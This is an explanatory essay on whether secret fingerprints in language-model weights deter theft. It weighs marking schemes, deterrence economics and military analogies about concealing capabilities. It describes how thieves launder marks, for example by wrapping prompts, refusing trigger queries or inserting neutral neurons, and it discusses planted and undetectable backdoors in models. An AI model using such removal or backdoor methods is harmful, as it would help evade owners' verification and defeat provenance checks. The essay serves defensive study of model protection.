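# Whether secret fingerprints in AI model weights can deter theft

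## How a mark in model weights is supposed to deter a thief

Developers of AI models can hide identifying marks in a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training, so that they can later recognise a stolen copy. Such a mark can deter theft only if potential thieves know about it. But a thief who understands how the mark works may be able to erase it, which would remove the deterrent.

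### Weights, marks and keys

A large language model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively small program for running them. Anyone who copies the file has the model. Theft is tempting because training a model costs far more than running one, according to figures from the research organisation RAND (2024). Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while someone who already had the weights could run a model for an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

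Stealing weights is different from distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. eSecurity Planet (2026) reported in *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* that US agencies had accused six China-based companies of large-scale distillation in September 2026. Owners mark weights to catch copies of the file itself, but a distilled model has its own weights.

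A mark is any feature of a model's weights or behaviour by which the owner can recognise a copy. Researchers mostly call it a "fingerprint" or "watermark", but they use the two words inconsistently. Some marks are traits that a trained model has anyway, such as patterns in its parameters or its characteristic answers to a fixed set of questions. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, calls these "intrinsic". The owner adds other marks on purpose. The scheme is the method for embedding and detecting these added marks, and the key is the set of secret values that the scheme uses for one model or copy.

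An owner can mark a model by changing its weights directly. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) did this with a 128-bit message recording the time and origin of a copy, down to the data centre or server. They added an error-correcting code, picked weights at random within one layer, and shifted each by 6σ/√R, where σ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights and R is the number of weights picked, so the shifts get smaller as more weights are used. An owner who knows the positions can add up the shifts to recover the message. Computing the mark took a tenth of a second on one graphics chip, and the whole message survived a short round of fine-tuning (further training on new data). Brown and colleagues did not test deliberate removal, so their result tells us more about whether the mark survives accidental damage than whether it survives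 a thief's attempts to remove it.

The other way is to train the model to give chosen responses to secret triggers. The owner chooses triggers x₁, x₂ and so on, with a response y for each, and fine-tunes the model to minimise the sum of −log p(y | x) over all the pairs, which makes each response the likely continuation of its trigger. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, trained classifiers to give deliberately wrong labels to a secret set of inputs. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) applied the idea to chatbots, with triggers that combine a random secret string and the instruction "FINGERPRINT".

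Triggers made of random strings stand out, so whoever hosts a stolen model can filter them. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses triggers in everyday English, such as "Proteins are the building blocks of life, and they play a vital role". An ordinary model would presumably continue with "in", while the marked model continues with "as enzymes in the body", which makes sense but is just unusual enough to recognise.

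One such answer proves little, since an unrelated model might give it by chance, so the owner tries several triggers. In their main set-up, Nasery and colleagues choose the response word at random from three candidates just outside the model's most probable continuations. By their bound, an unmarked model has less than a 1 in 7,000 chance of producing the expected word on all ten of ten triggers.

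### Two ways of checking

An owner who suspects that a model is a stolen copy can read its weights, or can query the running model and examine its output. Reading the weights requires the file, while querying requires only the access that any user of the thief's service has. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) presents a way to mark models for companies that license one model to many customers. Liu, Shin and Wang expect owners to get the file through a court order or a grey-market purchase. Their method named the right licensee in up to 100% of trials when it used the weights, and in at least 98.8% when it used only the probabilities of the output words.

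A variant of the second route requires even less access. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes a scheme that leaves a statistical trace in everything the model writes, so an owner can test a piece of suspect text without reaching the thief's system.

The thief can act in the meantime. *iSeal* (2025), a paper on encrypted fingerprints, points out that model thieves control both the weights and the process that runs them. They can therefore launder the model, which means altering the weights, or filtering inputs and outputs, until the mark no longer shows. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) lists the usual means: fine-tuning, pruning (deleting some weights), quantisation (storing them less precisely), merging with another model, and changing the prompt. Some of this costs almost nothing. When Nasery and colleagues wrapped each question to a model with 1,024 marks in an extra instruction, the detection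 rate fell from 99% to 55%. (Training the model on such wrappers beforehand brought it back to 98.5%.)

A mark survives if the owner can still detect it after laundering. Laundering is more likely to remove the mark if the thief knows what to look for. Adi and colleagues noted that anyone who learns the key to an earlier scheme can remove its mark, which is the basic reason for keeping keys secret.

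### Recognising, tracing and deterring

The simplest use of a mark is to show that a suspect model is a copy. Copying was at issue in 2024, when a team released Llama3-V, a model derived from someone else's MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Xu and colleagues recount that the team admitted this and withdrew the model after public scrutiny.

Tracing also shows which copy leaked, so the owner has to mark every copy differently. Liu and colleagues give each licensee a codeword, a string of digits such as 31020501, and merge a matching set of small pre-trained modules into that licensee's weights. They argue that the extra work is justified because proof of ownership establishes an infringement but doesn't identify who is responsible. The time-and-place message that Brown and colleagues embed serves a similar purpose for copies inside the developer's own data centres.

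Both uses come after the theft, and neither depends on what the thief believed. A mark nobody has heard of can trace a leak as well as a famous one, perhaps better. Deterrence has to work before the theft. The U.S. Department of Justice defines it as preventing an act "by increasing the perceived risk of detection or sanction", so a working mark does not deter a thief who thinks it is made up.

In January 2024, someone posted a model from the French company Mistral online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. His statement, quoted in VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, described the leaked version as watermarked, so the watermark did not prevent the leak. Mensch did not say whether the watermark led Mistral to the customer, or whether the employee knew about it. A watermark can't deter someone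 who doesn't know about it, so the case is weak evidence for or against deterrence.

### The thief's calculation

In economists' standard model of an offender's choice, Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974) assumes that people offend when they expect to benefit more than they would by spending their time and resources on something else. On this view, offenders' costs and benefits differ from other people's, but their basic motivation need not.

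For stolen weights, let G be what the thief gains from stealing, over and above the next best option, and let L be what the thief loses if the owner identifies them and a penalty follows. Several things have to happen before the penalty arrives. Let m be the thief's belief, as a probability, that the copy carries a surviving mark. Let c be the chance that anyone ever checks the stolen model, and a the chance that a match has consequences, such as a lawsuit, a prosecution or a lost contract. The expected loss is the product of all four, and the threat deters the thief when

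m × c × a × L > G.

Dividing through gives the belief threshold, the lowest m at which this thief prefers not to steal:

m* = G / (c × a × L).

Suppose G = 100, L = 400, c = 0.6 and a = 0.8. These figures are illustrative, and the unit does not matter. G/L is 0.25 and c × a is 0.48, so the threshold is 0.25 / 0.48, or about 0.52. A thief who puts the chance of a surviving mark at 0.4 steals the weights, because the expected loss is about 77 and the gain is 100. If the thief puts that chance at 0.6, the expected loss rises to about 115, which is more than the gain, so the thief leaves the weights alone.

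The belief m is the product of two probabilities, that the copy has a mark and that the mark, if present, survives laundering. A thief who is certain the copy has a mark but gives it an even chance of surviving has an m of 0.5 and still steals. If the first probability is 0.8, the second must reach about 0.65 to deter the thief. An announcement can raise the first probability if the thief believes it, but any technical detail it includes may lower the second, which is the dilemma described at the opening.

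The rule is crude. It assumes the thief is risk-neutral and keeps G even after getting caught (otherwise the forfeited gain belongs in L), and it ignores other ways of getting caught, such as access logs. It also treats the size of the penalty and the chance of suffering it as interchangeable, so doubling L has the same effect as doubling m. Research on ordinary crime suggests otherwise. The US National Institute of Justice, in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". The criminologist Daniel Nagin, whose work that summary draws on, specifically emphasizes the certainty of apprehension, which he treats in *Deterrence* as a refinement of the older view about certain punishment. If weight thieves behave like other offenders, an owner gains more by making detection believable than by threatening larger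 damages. They may not, since the research concerns criminal justice and some weight thieves are companies or governments.

In what follows, c stays at 0.6 and a at 0.8, and only m varies. But if c falls below about 0.31 and the other figures are unchanged, even a thief who is certain that a mark survives will steal, because the expected loss is then smaller than the gain. A thief who runs the model only on private machines for private purposes brings c close to zero. Nasery and colleagues state that checking each recipient's copy by query assumes that the recipient deploys the model publicly.

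### Four kinds of thief

RAND grades attackers into five categories by their resources and capabilities. For deterrence, it is more useful to sort attackers by what they know about the marks and what they can test.

A customer or partner with a licensed copy already holds the weights lawfully, can experiment on them in private for as long as they like, and may have read about the marks in their contract. They lack the key, so they cannot confirm that their laundering worked. Two licensees working together have an advantage, because if their copies answer the same question differently, the difference may be a mark. But the owner knows every licensee's name and can probably sue them, so L is easiest to picture for this kind of thief.

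Insiders, meaning the developer's own staff, may know much more. An engineer who helped build the scheme knows whether the marks are real, and perhaps where an unmarked copy is stored. Public statements will hardly change that engineer's m. Other employees may have access to the weights but know no more about the marks than an outsider. The experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed about many kinds of attack but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

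A criminal group that breaks in from outside usually has only the stolen file and whatever the owner has published. It can alter the file to try to remove the mark and then test the result, but it has to guess what to test for. It also has to make money by selling the weights or access to a service that runs on them, and either gives the owner something to check. So c may be fairly high for this group. The lower value is more likely to be a, since the owner may recognise the model but be unable to find anyone to punish.

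State services are the hardest thieves to deter. RAND says that well-resourced states use dedicated teams that tailor their research to each target, and that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years. A service with that much time inside a developer's network could look for the fingerprinting scheme and its keys as well as the weights. It can also afford laundering that would bankrupt a smaller thief. Liu and colleagues assume an adversary with limited computing power, which is reasonable for a licensee but not for a state. A state may also want the model only for its own closed networks. If that lowers c to 0.05, even a service certain that its copy carries a surviving mark expects to lose 16, on the illustrative figures, against a gain of 100.

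## What has to stay secret, and how much durability secrecy adds

The thieves described above differ mainly in what they know about an owner's marks. That knowledge has four parts, and an owner can reveal one while keeping the others secret.

### Four secrets

An owner can keep the existence of the marks secret. A thief who has never heard of model fingerprinting will probably run the stolen copy as it is. But this secret is worth less than the others. *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (2020) ranks what an attacker may know from weakest to strongest: that a mark exists, how the scheme works, and part of the mark itself.

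The fingerprinting scheme is a separate secret from the marks themselves. Someone who knows the scheme knows what kind of marks to look for, but not the exact marks in a given copy.

A fingerprint's secret key can leak in part. *MeMark* (2026) describes a scheme for spiking neural networks, a niche type whose units communicate in pulses. In one of its experiments, an attacker learns some of the marked positions and the value each should hold, then retrains the model for 250 steps to push those values the wrong way. This flipped the value at every leaked position but left all the other positions readable, at every leak size tested.

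The last thing to keep secret is which copies are marked and which mark each one carries. Liu and colleagues, who give each licensee's copy its own mark, assume that the unmarked base model stays as confidential as the triggers. Their method adds the mark to the base weights, so anyone who had both versions could presumably find it by subtraction. A thief who found an unmarked copy in an old archive could use it instead of a marked copy, or use it to locate the marks.

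The belief m has two parts, the chance that the copy has a mark and the chance that the mark survives. What the thief knows about whether marks exist, and which copies have them, affects the first part. Knowledge of the scheme and the keys affects the second. An owner who wants to deter theft has good reason to reveal that marks exist and no reason to publish the keys. It is harder to decide whether to reveal the scheme.

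### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers settled a similar question long ago. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The usual reasons are that designs leak because many people have to know them, that a leaked key is easier to replace than a leaked design, and that publication lets friendly outsiders look for flaws.

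Watermark researchers often adopt the same rule. *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (2026), a paper on watermarks in AI-written text, assumes an attacker who knows how the watermark works but lacks its key. According to the paper, this is realistic because providers have published designs and outsiders can work out unpublished ones.

If marks in weights met this standard, the dilemma would disappear, because an owner could publish the scheme and keep only the keys secret. But the standard is harder to meet for a mark than for a cipher. An eavesdropper who intercepts an encrypted message without the key has nothing of value, and scrambling the message further won't make it readable. A weight thief already has a working model, and doesn't need to read or even find the mark, only to make it unusable without ruining the model.

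*Kerckhoffs-Compliant Watermarking for Physical Design IP Protection* (2026), which concerns marks hidden in chip layouts, describes what a thief who knows everything except the key can do. The thief can blindly alter a broad range of places where a mark might be, or guess from visible features which places are marked. Neither requires breaking any cryptography. Whether the mark survives depends on how much blind alteration the stolen product can take before it is no longer worth stealing, which the strength of the key does not affect.

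Unlike a bank whose key has leaked, the owner also cannot replace the key after a theft, because the stolen copy keeps its old mark. If the owner checks for the mark by querying the copy, the thief controls the machine that receives the queries and returns the answers.

The owner still has one advantage, because a thief without the key can't test whether laundering the model removed the fingerprint. Even a thief who succeeded would be left with some doubt.

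### Ten schemes against a thief who knows the method

In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) applied something close to Kerckhoffs's test to ten fingerprinting schemes for language models. One is the scheme with everyday-English triggers described earlier, which Nasery had published with a different team the same year.

In this threat model, the thief has the full weights, can alter them offline, and offers the model to the public as a service. The scheme is public, so the thief can generate marks of the same kind, but doesn't know the random choices behind the owner's actual marks. The thief also has no other model of equal quality that could rewrite the answers, since a thief who had one would have little reason to steal. The owner can only send queries to the service.

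The main measure is the evasion rate, the share of the owner's trigger queries that fail to produce a match. Nasery and colleagues also measured how useful the model remained on four benchmarks covering instruction-following, mathematics, graduate-level science and factual recall. They tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with roughly 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, each carrying 16 or 128 marks.

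The paper's summary lists an evasion rate of 100% for eight of the ten schemes. The rate was 94% for EditMF, which teaches the model the names of characters in invented novels, and 65% for a domain-specific watermark, which leaves a statistical trace in the model's answers on one subject, such as medicine. Evasion usually reduced the model's usefulness by less than a tenth, and often by less than a twentieth.

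Some of these figures depend on how the owner checks. When the owner accepted the expected words anywhere in the reply, evasion fell to 95% for the Chain & Hash scheme and to about 90% for FPEdit. For EditMF, asking each question in four wordings limited evasion to about 70% on a Llama model.

The evasion rate also counts single queries, while an owner can combine the results of many. For the domain-specific watermark, a query counted as a match if an unmarked model would show a trace that strong less than once in a hundred tries. If 35 queries in 100 still match, and chance would produce about one, the owner can be practically certain that the model carries the mark, so the mark survived the attack by the definition used here. Nasery and colleagues make a similar point about repeated queries, but they warn that a thief might learn which subject the owner asks about and block it. Combining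 queries doesn't help when a scheme has 100% evasion, because no queries still match.

The study by Nasery and colleagues covers only checks that query the model, a large gap that they acknowledge. They leave attacks on checks that read the weights to future work, so the study doesn't cover cases where the owner obtains the thief's file.

### Would hiding the scheme have helped?

Nasery and colleagues didn't test a thief who was ignorant of the scheme, so their results answer this question only indirectly. They trace the failures to four weaknesses, each of which belongs to a whole family of schemes:

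- The owner's check relies on the model reciting a memorised response exactly.
- The model is unusually confident when it gives that response.
- The trigger queries look unnatural.
- Statistical traces of the mark leak into ordinary answers.

Seven of the ten schemes rely on exact recitation, and four use unnatural queries. A thief who doesn't know which scheme the owner chose can still guess its family, or prepare for several at once.

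Secrecy probably adds more durability to some schemes than to others. Against three of the schemes that use unnatural queries, Nasery and colleagues had the model decline such queries, which barely reduced its usefulness. A cautious thief might do that without having heard of any particular scheme, so secrecy would have added very little there. For the other schemes, they tailored the attack to the scheme, and a method that worked well on several of them did little against EditMF. A thief who didn't know the scheme would have had to try several methods with no way to tell which had succeeded. Secrecy might have made those schemes more durable, though we can't tell how much from this study.

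A direct comparison exists for older systems. Lee, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, tested 11 schemes for image classifiers against two kinds of attacker. The first knew that the model was marked but not which scheme was used, and so was in the same position as a thief who has read an announcement without technical details. The second knew the scheme but did not have the owner's trigger images or the pictures they were made from. Both had the stolen model and the same supply of test data.

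Secrecy made no difference to the number of schemes broken. All 11 failed against attacks designed with knowledge of the scheme, and each also failed against at least two of the six attacks that required no such knowledge. One of those six broke every scheme but should not count as laundering, because the attacker only adds a rival mark and leaves the owner's in place. Excluding it does not change the count, because another of the six, in which the attacker recognises and deflects the owner's test queries, also broke all 11.

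That result may not apply to newer marks. The trigger images in these schemes were deliberately unlike the model's normal inputs, which made them easy to spot. Lee and colleagues studied image classifiers, whereas a language model accepts a far wider range of inputs in which to hide a query.

### When the owner reads the weights

For a time, marks that the owner checks by reading the weights looked even worse. An attack in *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (Yan, Pan and colleagues, 2023) reduced verification success to chance for nine published schemes. The attack is scheme-blind, meaning the attacker doesn't have to know what kind of mark the model carries or whether it carries one. It also needs no training or data and doesn't change the model's behaviour at all.

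The attack exploits the fact that the owner's check in these schemes looks up particular weights by position. Yan and colleagues insert extra neurons that have no effect on the output but shift the positions of the existing weights. The check then reads the wrong numbers, even though the mark is still in the file.

Because the mark is still there, the owner may be able to recover it. Yan and colleagues tested a defence that removes the extra neurons, but it restored the mark only if the defender had the original marked model. They presented this as a limitation, but a developer would normally still have the original after a leak.

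Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, removed the need for the original. They argue that the extra neurons' signals must cancel out wherever they arrive, or the model would behave differently. This leaves a regular pattern, which an owner can find by running a few inputs through the model. The owner can then rewrite the network into a compact form on which the old check works. Jiang and colleagues recovered the mark in every test, including tests that combined several versions of the attack.

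They worked on convolutional networks, which have long been used for images. Their method doesn't carry its corrections across attention layers, which standard language models contain throughout. So the recovery is good news for owners of image models, but it is only suggestive evidence for language models.

For language models, evidence also suggests that removal depends on the type of mark. Xu and colleagues define fingerprint removal as erasing a mark without prior knowledge of the specific fingerprint, so researchers in this field treat an attacker without the key as the normal case. *MEraser* (2025) reports that earlier removal methods often worked on one type of fingerprint and failed on another. If so, hiding the type used to give real protection, because a thief might pick the wrong method. The paper presents its own method as effective across types, and to the extent that it is,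 hiding the type now protects less.

### Schemes that claim to survive an informed thief

Several recent schemes aim to work even when the thief knows the method. *SEAL* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025) hides the mark in facts the model already gets right, such as that Paris is the capital of France. It nudges the model's internal representation of "Paris" towards one of two secret directions, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. The model still answers "France". With 64 such facts, the owner can store 64 bits. A thief who wants to keep the model's knowledge should end up keeping the mark as well.

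According to the abstract, the fingerprint withstands adversaries who know both the mechanism and the embedded signatures. The experiment tests a less informed attacker, who knows the mechanism and which layers carry the mark, and fine-tunes only those layers, but doesn't know which facts the owner chose. After this attack, the owner recovered every bit correctly by reading the weights. When the owner queried the model instead, at most about 3% of the bits were wrong, or two out of 64. This shows that one kind of informed laundering fails, but a thief has others. The query check also needs the probabilities that the model gives to certain words, which a thief who runs the service can withhold.

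*iSeal* stores its secret key outside the model. A registration authority draws a key of 32 hexadecimal digits, which allows 16³², or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possibilities. The key sets up a small encoder that turns plain text into coded text, and the owner trains the model to decode it. To check a suspect model, a judge sends it coded text and measures how closely the reply resembles the original, using an error-correcting code to correct for any edits the thief makes. The scheme passed every verification on 12 models, against more than ten attacks. Coded text made with a wrong key never triggered the fingerprint, even when the key was nearly right.

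*iSeal*'s weak point may be its queries, which are not in natural language. Nasery and colleagues found that unnatural queries were a weakness in four other schemes, but *iSeal* was not among the ten they attacked. In *iSeal*'s main experiments, the thief retrains the model or edits its replies. A thief who refused to answer strange queries might avoid the check, although refusing in front of a judge could look suspicious.

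Liu and colleagues also report that their method is highly robust to attackers who adapt to it. They too use unusual triggers, such as rare punctuation or made-up words like "zephyrquartz". But they expect the owner to rely mainly on reading the weights, with queries as supporting evidence, so a thief whose service blocked the triggers would not defeat the main check.

All three results come from the schemes' designers. That is normal for new work, but several of the schemes that Nasery and colleagues broke had also been described as robust.

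### A mark for stolen data-centre copies

Brown and colleagues designed their mark with the theft of weights from a developer's own servers in mind. They assume the thief has already broken into a server that runs the model and reached the unencrypted weights. Because the thief can't physically carry the weights out, the file has to leave over the network, hidden in the model's ordinary replies to fake accounts, and slowly enough to avoid detection.

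Such a thief has a strong reason to compress the weights first. Brown and colleagues found that an attacker willing to repair the model afterwards with further training could compress it 16-fold with little loss, and perhaps as much as 100-fold. They looked at three defences and judged the mark the most promising.

The size of the shifts explains why the owner can read the mark. With σ again the standard deviation of the layer's weights, the shifts add up over all R marked weights to

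R × 6σ/√R = 6σ√R.

The sum of R unmarked weights has a standard deviation of only about σ√R. In the ideal case, the marked sum is therefore about six standard deviations from what chance would produce, however thinly the owner spreads the mark.

A thief who knows the scheme but not the positions could add random noise to every weight. Noise with standard deviation s adds variation of about s√R to the owner's sum, so s would have to be several times σ to hide the mark, and that much noise would ruin the layer. But a thief who has the key can subtract the shifts without damaging the model. Against noise, the design therefore satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle, since all the protection comes from the key. The calculation doesn't cover a thief who rearranges the weights, as Yan and colleagues did.

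The mark survived fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens at learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.001. The fine-tuning flipped fewer than 3% of the embedded bits, few enough for the error-correcting code to repair.

Even as a test of accidental damage, the fine-tuning was mild compared with what the thief the researchers describe would do. To repair a compressed model of 1.5 billion parameters, they trained it on about a billion tokens, some 800 times as many as in the watermark test. A watermark might well survive that much training because its shifts are spread so widely, but the fine-tuning result doesn't establish that it would.

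### Undetectable marks can still be removable

Cryptographers have studied backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that whoever trained the model can set off with a secret input. A mark that responds to triggers is a backdoor with a harmless purpose, so the model owner here corresponds to the person usually called the attacker in this research.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) has two main results, the first of which is a backdoor that can be added to any model. The backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Nobody else can find an input on which the altered model behaves differently from the original. But this guarantee only covers people who are limited to sending queries, so it doesn't cover a thief who can inspect the weights.

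The other result does hold against someone who has the full weights and even the training data. It applies only to certain learning algorithms that start from randomly chosen features, and the backdoor is inserted by tampering with those random choices. The result proves that such a backdoor can exist but doesn't provide a method for marking a large language model.

Owners usually add a trigger by training the model on examples, which in theory gives their secret less protection. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers a hidden rule that decides which inputs are triggers and is taught to the model only through labelled training examples. If those examples are enough to teach the model the rule, anyone else with the same number of them can learn it by running the same training. An owner therefore cannot use this method to install a rule that is too hard for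 others to learn. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the installer and the outsider both succeeded when the rule was simple, and neither did better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

This result doesn't let a weight thief read the owner's triggers out of the file, because the thief would also need many labelled examples, which the weights do not provide. The result also concerns only reconstructing the rule, not detecting or removing the mark. A mark trained in the ordinary way has no cryptographic guarantee behind it, so it stays hidden only as long as few examples get out.

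A thief might still be able to remove a truly undetectable mark. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove that one can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it.

These methods draw on random self-reducibility. For some problems, a person can get the answer to one question by asking other questions that look random. Suppose the correct answer for an input x is f(x), where f is linear, so that f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r) for any x and r. Someone who wants f(x) can pick a random r, ask the model for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtract. The model never receives x as an input, so if x is a secret trigger, it doesn't activate, and the user gets the correct answer without knowing that a trigger existed.

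The trick works only when the true answers have a suitable structure, and Goldwasser and colleagues stress that the guarantee depends on those answers, not the model. Questions in English have no obvious structure of this kind, so a thief could not apply the proof as it stands to a chatbot. But the proof does show that undetectability does not guarantee durability, since a thief may be able to remove a mark that nobody can find.

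### When secrecy matters

Whether an owner should hide the scheme depends on how well the mark survives against a thief who knows the scheme compared with one who doesn't. In the running example, the thief steals if m is below about 0.52. Suppose the thief puts the chance that the copy has a mark at 0.8 when the owner only announces marks, and at 0.95 when the owner also publishes the scheme, since outsiders can then examine it. All these figures are illustrative and assume that the thief judges the mark's chance of survival correctly.

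| Type of mark | Chance of survival, scheme hidden | Chance of survival, scheme published | m, scheme hidden | m, scheme published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survives an informed thief | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Depends on a hidden scheme | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Falls to scheme-blind removal | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

If the mark survives removal attempts by a thief who knows how the scheme works, the owner can publish the scheme and keep only the keys secret. In the example, publishing deters theft a little more, because the thief becomes surer that the mark is real. Outsiders can also test the scheme, and the owner may be able to prove that a particular model carries a mark without revealing the key.

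If a thief can remove the mark without knowing the scheme, keeping the scheme secret doesn't protect the mark. Even a thief who was certain that the copy had a mark would put m at only 0.3 and steal the model. To deter that thief, the owner needs a mark that is harder to remove.

The dilemma exists only between these two. With the figures above, it arises when the mark has at least a 65% chance of surviving if the scheme is hidden and less than a 55% chance if it is published. In that range, the owner can deter theft only by keeping the method secret. The boundaries also depend on the thief. A licensee with more to lose has a lower threshold, and the "hidden" columns don't apply to an insider who helped build the scheme, because that person already knows it.

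Published schemes are hard to sort in this way because few researchers have tested the same mark against both kinds of thief. Scheme-blind removal clearly defeats the 11 image schemes that Lee and colleagues tested when the owner checks by query. It probably also defeats language-model schemes with unnatural triggers, at least where the thief controls the service. The nine weight-reading schemes that Yan and colleagues defeated were also vulnerable to it in 2023, but owners can now recover those marks on image networks.

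SEAL, *iSeal* and the method of Liu and colleagues might survive an informed thief, but the evidence comes from their own designers. The domain-specific watermark has somewhat better support, since it partly withstood an attack by an outside team. Whether Brown and colleagues' mark would survive is unknown, because nobody has reported trying to remove it.

Marks with natural-looking triggers, such as Chain & Hash and the everyday-English scheme, are the most likely to depend on a hidden scheme, because they failed when the thief knew the method and the thief has no simple way to filter their queries. These schemes are already public, so an owner who relied on one could hide only that they had chosen it, or would have to invent a private variation. To learn how much durability this secrecy would add, someone could give the same marked language model to two teams, tell one of them the scheme,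 and compare the results. Lee and colleagues made that comparison for image classifiers in 2021, but none of the language-model studies described here has repeated it.

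## Announcing marks without describing them

In announced but undisclosed marking, an owner says publicly that its models are marked but keeps the scheme and the keys secret. The aim is to deter thieves without teaching them how to remove the marks. The announcement can be a clause in a licence, a line in the model's documentation or a statement to the press.

With silent marking, the owner embeds the same marks but tells nobody. This doesn't deter theft, but it probably identifies more thieves than announced marking does, because a thief who doesn't suspect a mark has no reason to try to remove it.

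Research on fingerprinting is public, so a well-read thief may suspect a mark even if the owner says nothing. Suppose the thief puts the chance of a mark at 0.3 without an announcement and 0.8 with one, and gives any mark a 0.7 chance of surviving. Then m is 0.21 without an announcement, far below the running example's threshold of about 0.52, and 0.56 with one, just above the threshold. These figures are illustrative, like the others in the example, and assume that the thief largely believes the owner.

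### Weapons that stop working once the enemy knows

Armed forces have faced this choice for decades. In *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, the political scientists Green and Long (2017) discuss "clandestine capabilities", which may not work at all once an adversary learns of them. For example, a way of disabling missiles through a software flaw may stop working because the enemy can fix the flaw, whereas a new tank still works after the enemy hears about it.

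Their title comes from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life in response to any nuclear attack, but keeps it secret from the Americans. A secret capability does not deter. If a state only asserts that it has the capability, the adversary may not believe it (an American general in the film calls the machine "an obvious commie trick"). A demonstration is more convincing, but it may show the adversary how to build a countermeasure, and then the state loses both the weapon and the deterrent. Announcing that a model is marked without describing the marks is a bare assertion, so its main weakness is that thieves may not believe it.

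Green and Long propose two tests for deciding what to reveal. The first is how unique the capability is, since losing a replaceable one does a state less harm. The second is how well the adversary could respond, in cost and in time. In International Security's podcast episode *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), Long said a state can freely reveal a capability if it has others like it and the adversary would need years to respond, but should permanently conceal a unique capability that the adversary could easily counter. Long called the remaining combinations "a little more mixed".

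American tracking of Soviet missile submarines shows how the choice between secrecy and openness can change. In the 1960s the tracking gave the United States a warning of major war that few other sources could provide. American officials expected the Soviets to fix the weakness quickly if they learned of it, so they kept the tracking secret until a spy ring around John Walker in the US Navy gave it away. The Soviets responded with longer-range missiles, which let their submarines stay near home, protected by other forces, and the United States needed years to recover part of what it had lost. By the 1980s American officials had decided the Soviets would struggle to build quiet submarines however much they knew. Navy chiefs then discussed the tracking far more openly, including in testimony to Congress.

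CANOPY WING is an example of a capability best kept permanently secret. According to East German intelligence sources, it was an American programme of the early 1980s for disrupting Soviet command systems, including those that controlled nuclear forces. The Soviets could apparently have fixed the weaknesses it targeted without much difficulty, so the United States gave no hint of the programme. By contrast, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air-defence conversations after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. Green and Long suggest that it could accept the risk because the interception method was not unique and the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul.

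The case of stealth aircraft comes closest to what a model owner would want. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets see that stealth worked while apparently feeding them false information about how. A CIA assessment in 1988 found no evidence of a Soviet system for countering it. The history is uncertain, partly because it relies on one of the people who planned the deception, and Green and Long say only that the policy "may have bolstered deterrence". Still, the case suggests that a state can show for several years what a technology achieves without revealing how it works.

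### Applying the two tests to marks

An owner can replace marks fairly easily before a theft. They can put several kinds of mark in the same model, switch to another scheme for the next release, and use access logs. But the owner can't replace the marks in a stolen copy, so an announcement that turns out to be a mistake affects every copy already in someone else's hands.

How well a thief can respond depends on what the owner has revealed. A thief who knows only that marks exist can attempt scheme-blind removal, while one who also knows the scheme can tailor the attack to it. An owner may therefore have reason to announce the marks but keep the scheme secret. If a mark depends on a hidden scheme, the scheme resembles CANOPY WING, because the thief can easily counter it once it is known. The existence of the mark is more like submarine tracking in the 1980s, if scheme-blind removal usually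 fails. If such removal usually succeeds, an announcement mostly helps the thief, and silence at least preserves the chance of catching a careless one.

Long also argues that a state that reveals a capability during a crisis may gain only a couple of years, because the adversary can back down, fix the weakness and try again. Similarly, a thief deterred by marks today may return when removal methods have improved. But a delay may be worth more to a model's owner than to a state in a territorial dispute, since a model loses value as better ones appear.

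*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long 2020), the journal version of the argument, drew published replies. In *Article Review 145*, Holmes (2020) objects to treating concealment and disclosure as alternatives. Holmes argues that a navy could show that it can hit ships from a given distance while hiding the technical details of the missile. A model owner could similarly say which kinds of alteration its marks survive, such as a stated amount of fine-tuning, without naming the scheme. That would be more informative than saying only that marks exist, but it would also tell the thief which kinds of alteration are not worth trying.

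Holmes adds that a completely secret weapon tends to perform badly because nobody has practised with it under realistic conditions. This objection applies strongly to marks, since an owner who shows a scheme to no one will not learn of its flaws in time. The owner could reduce the problem by paying a few people to test the scheme in confidence.

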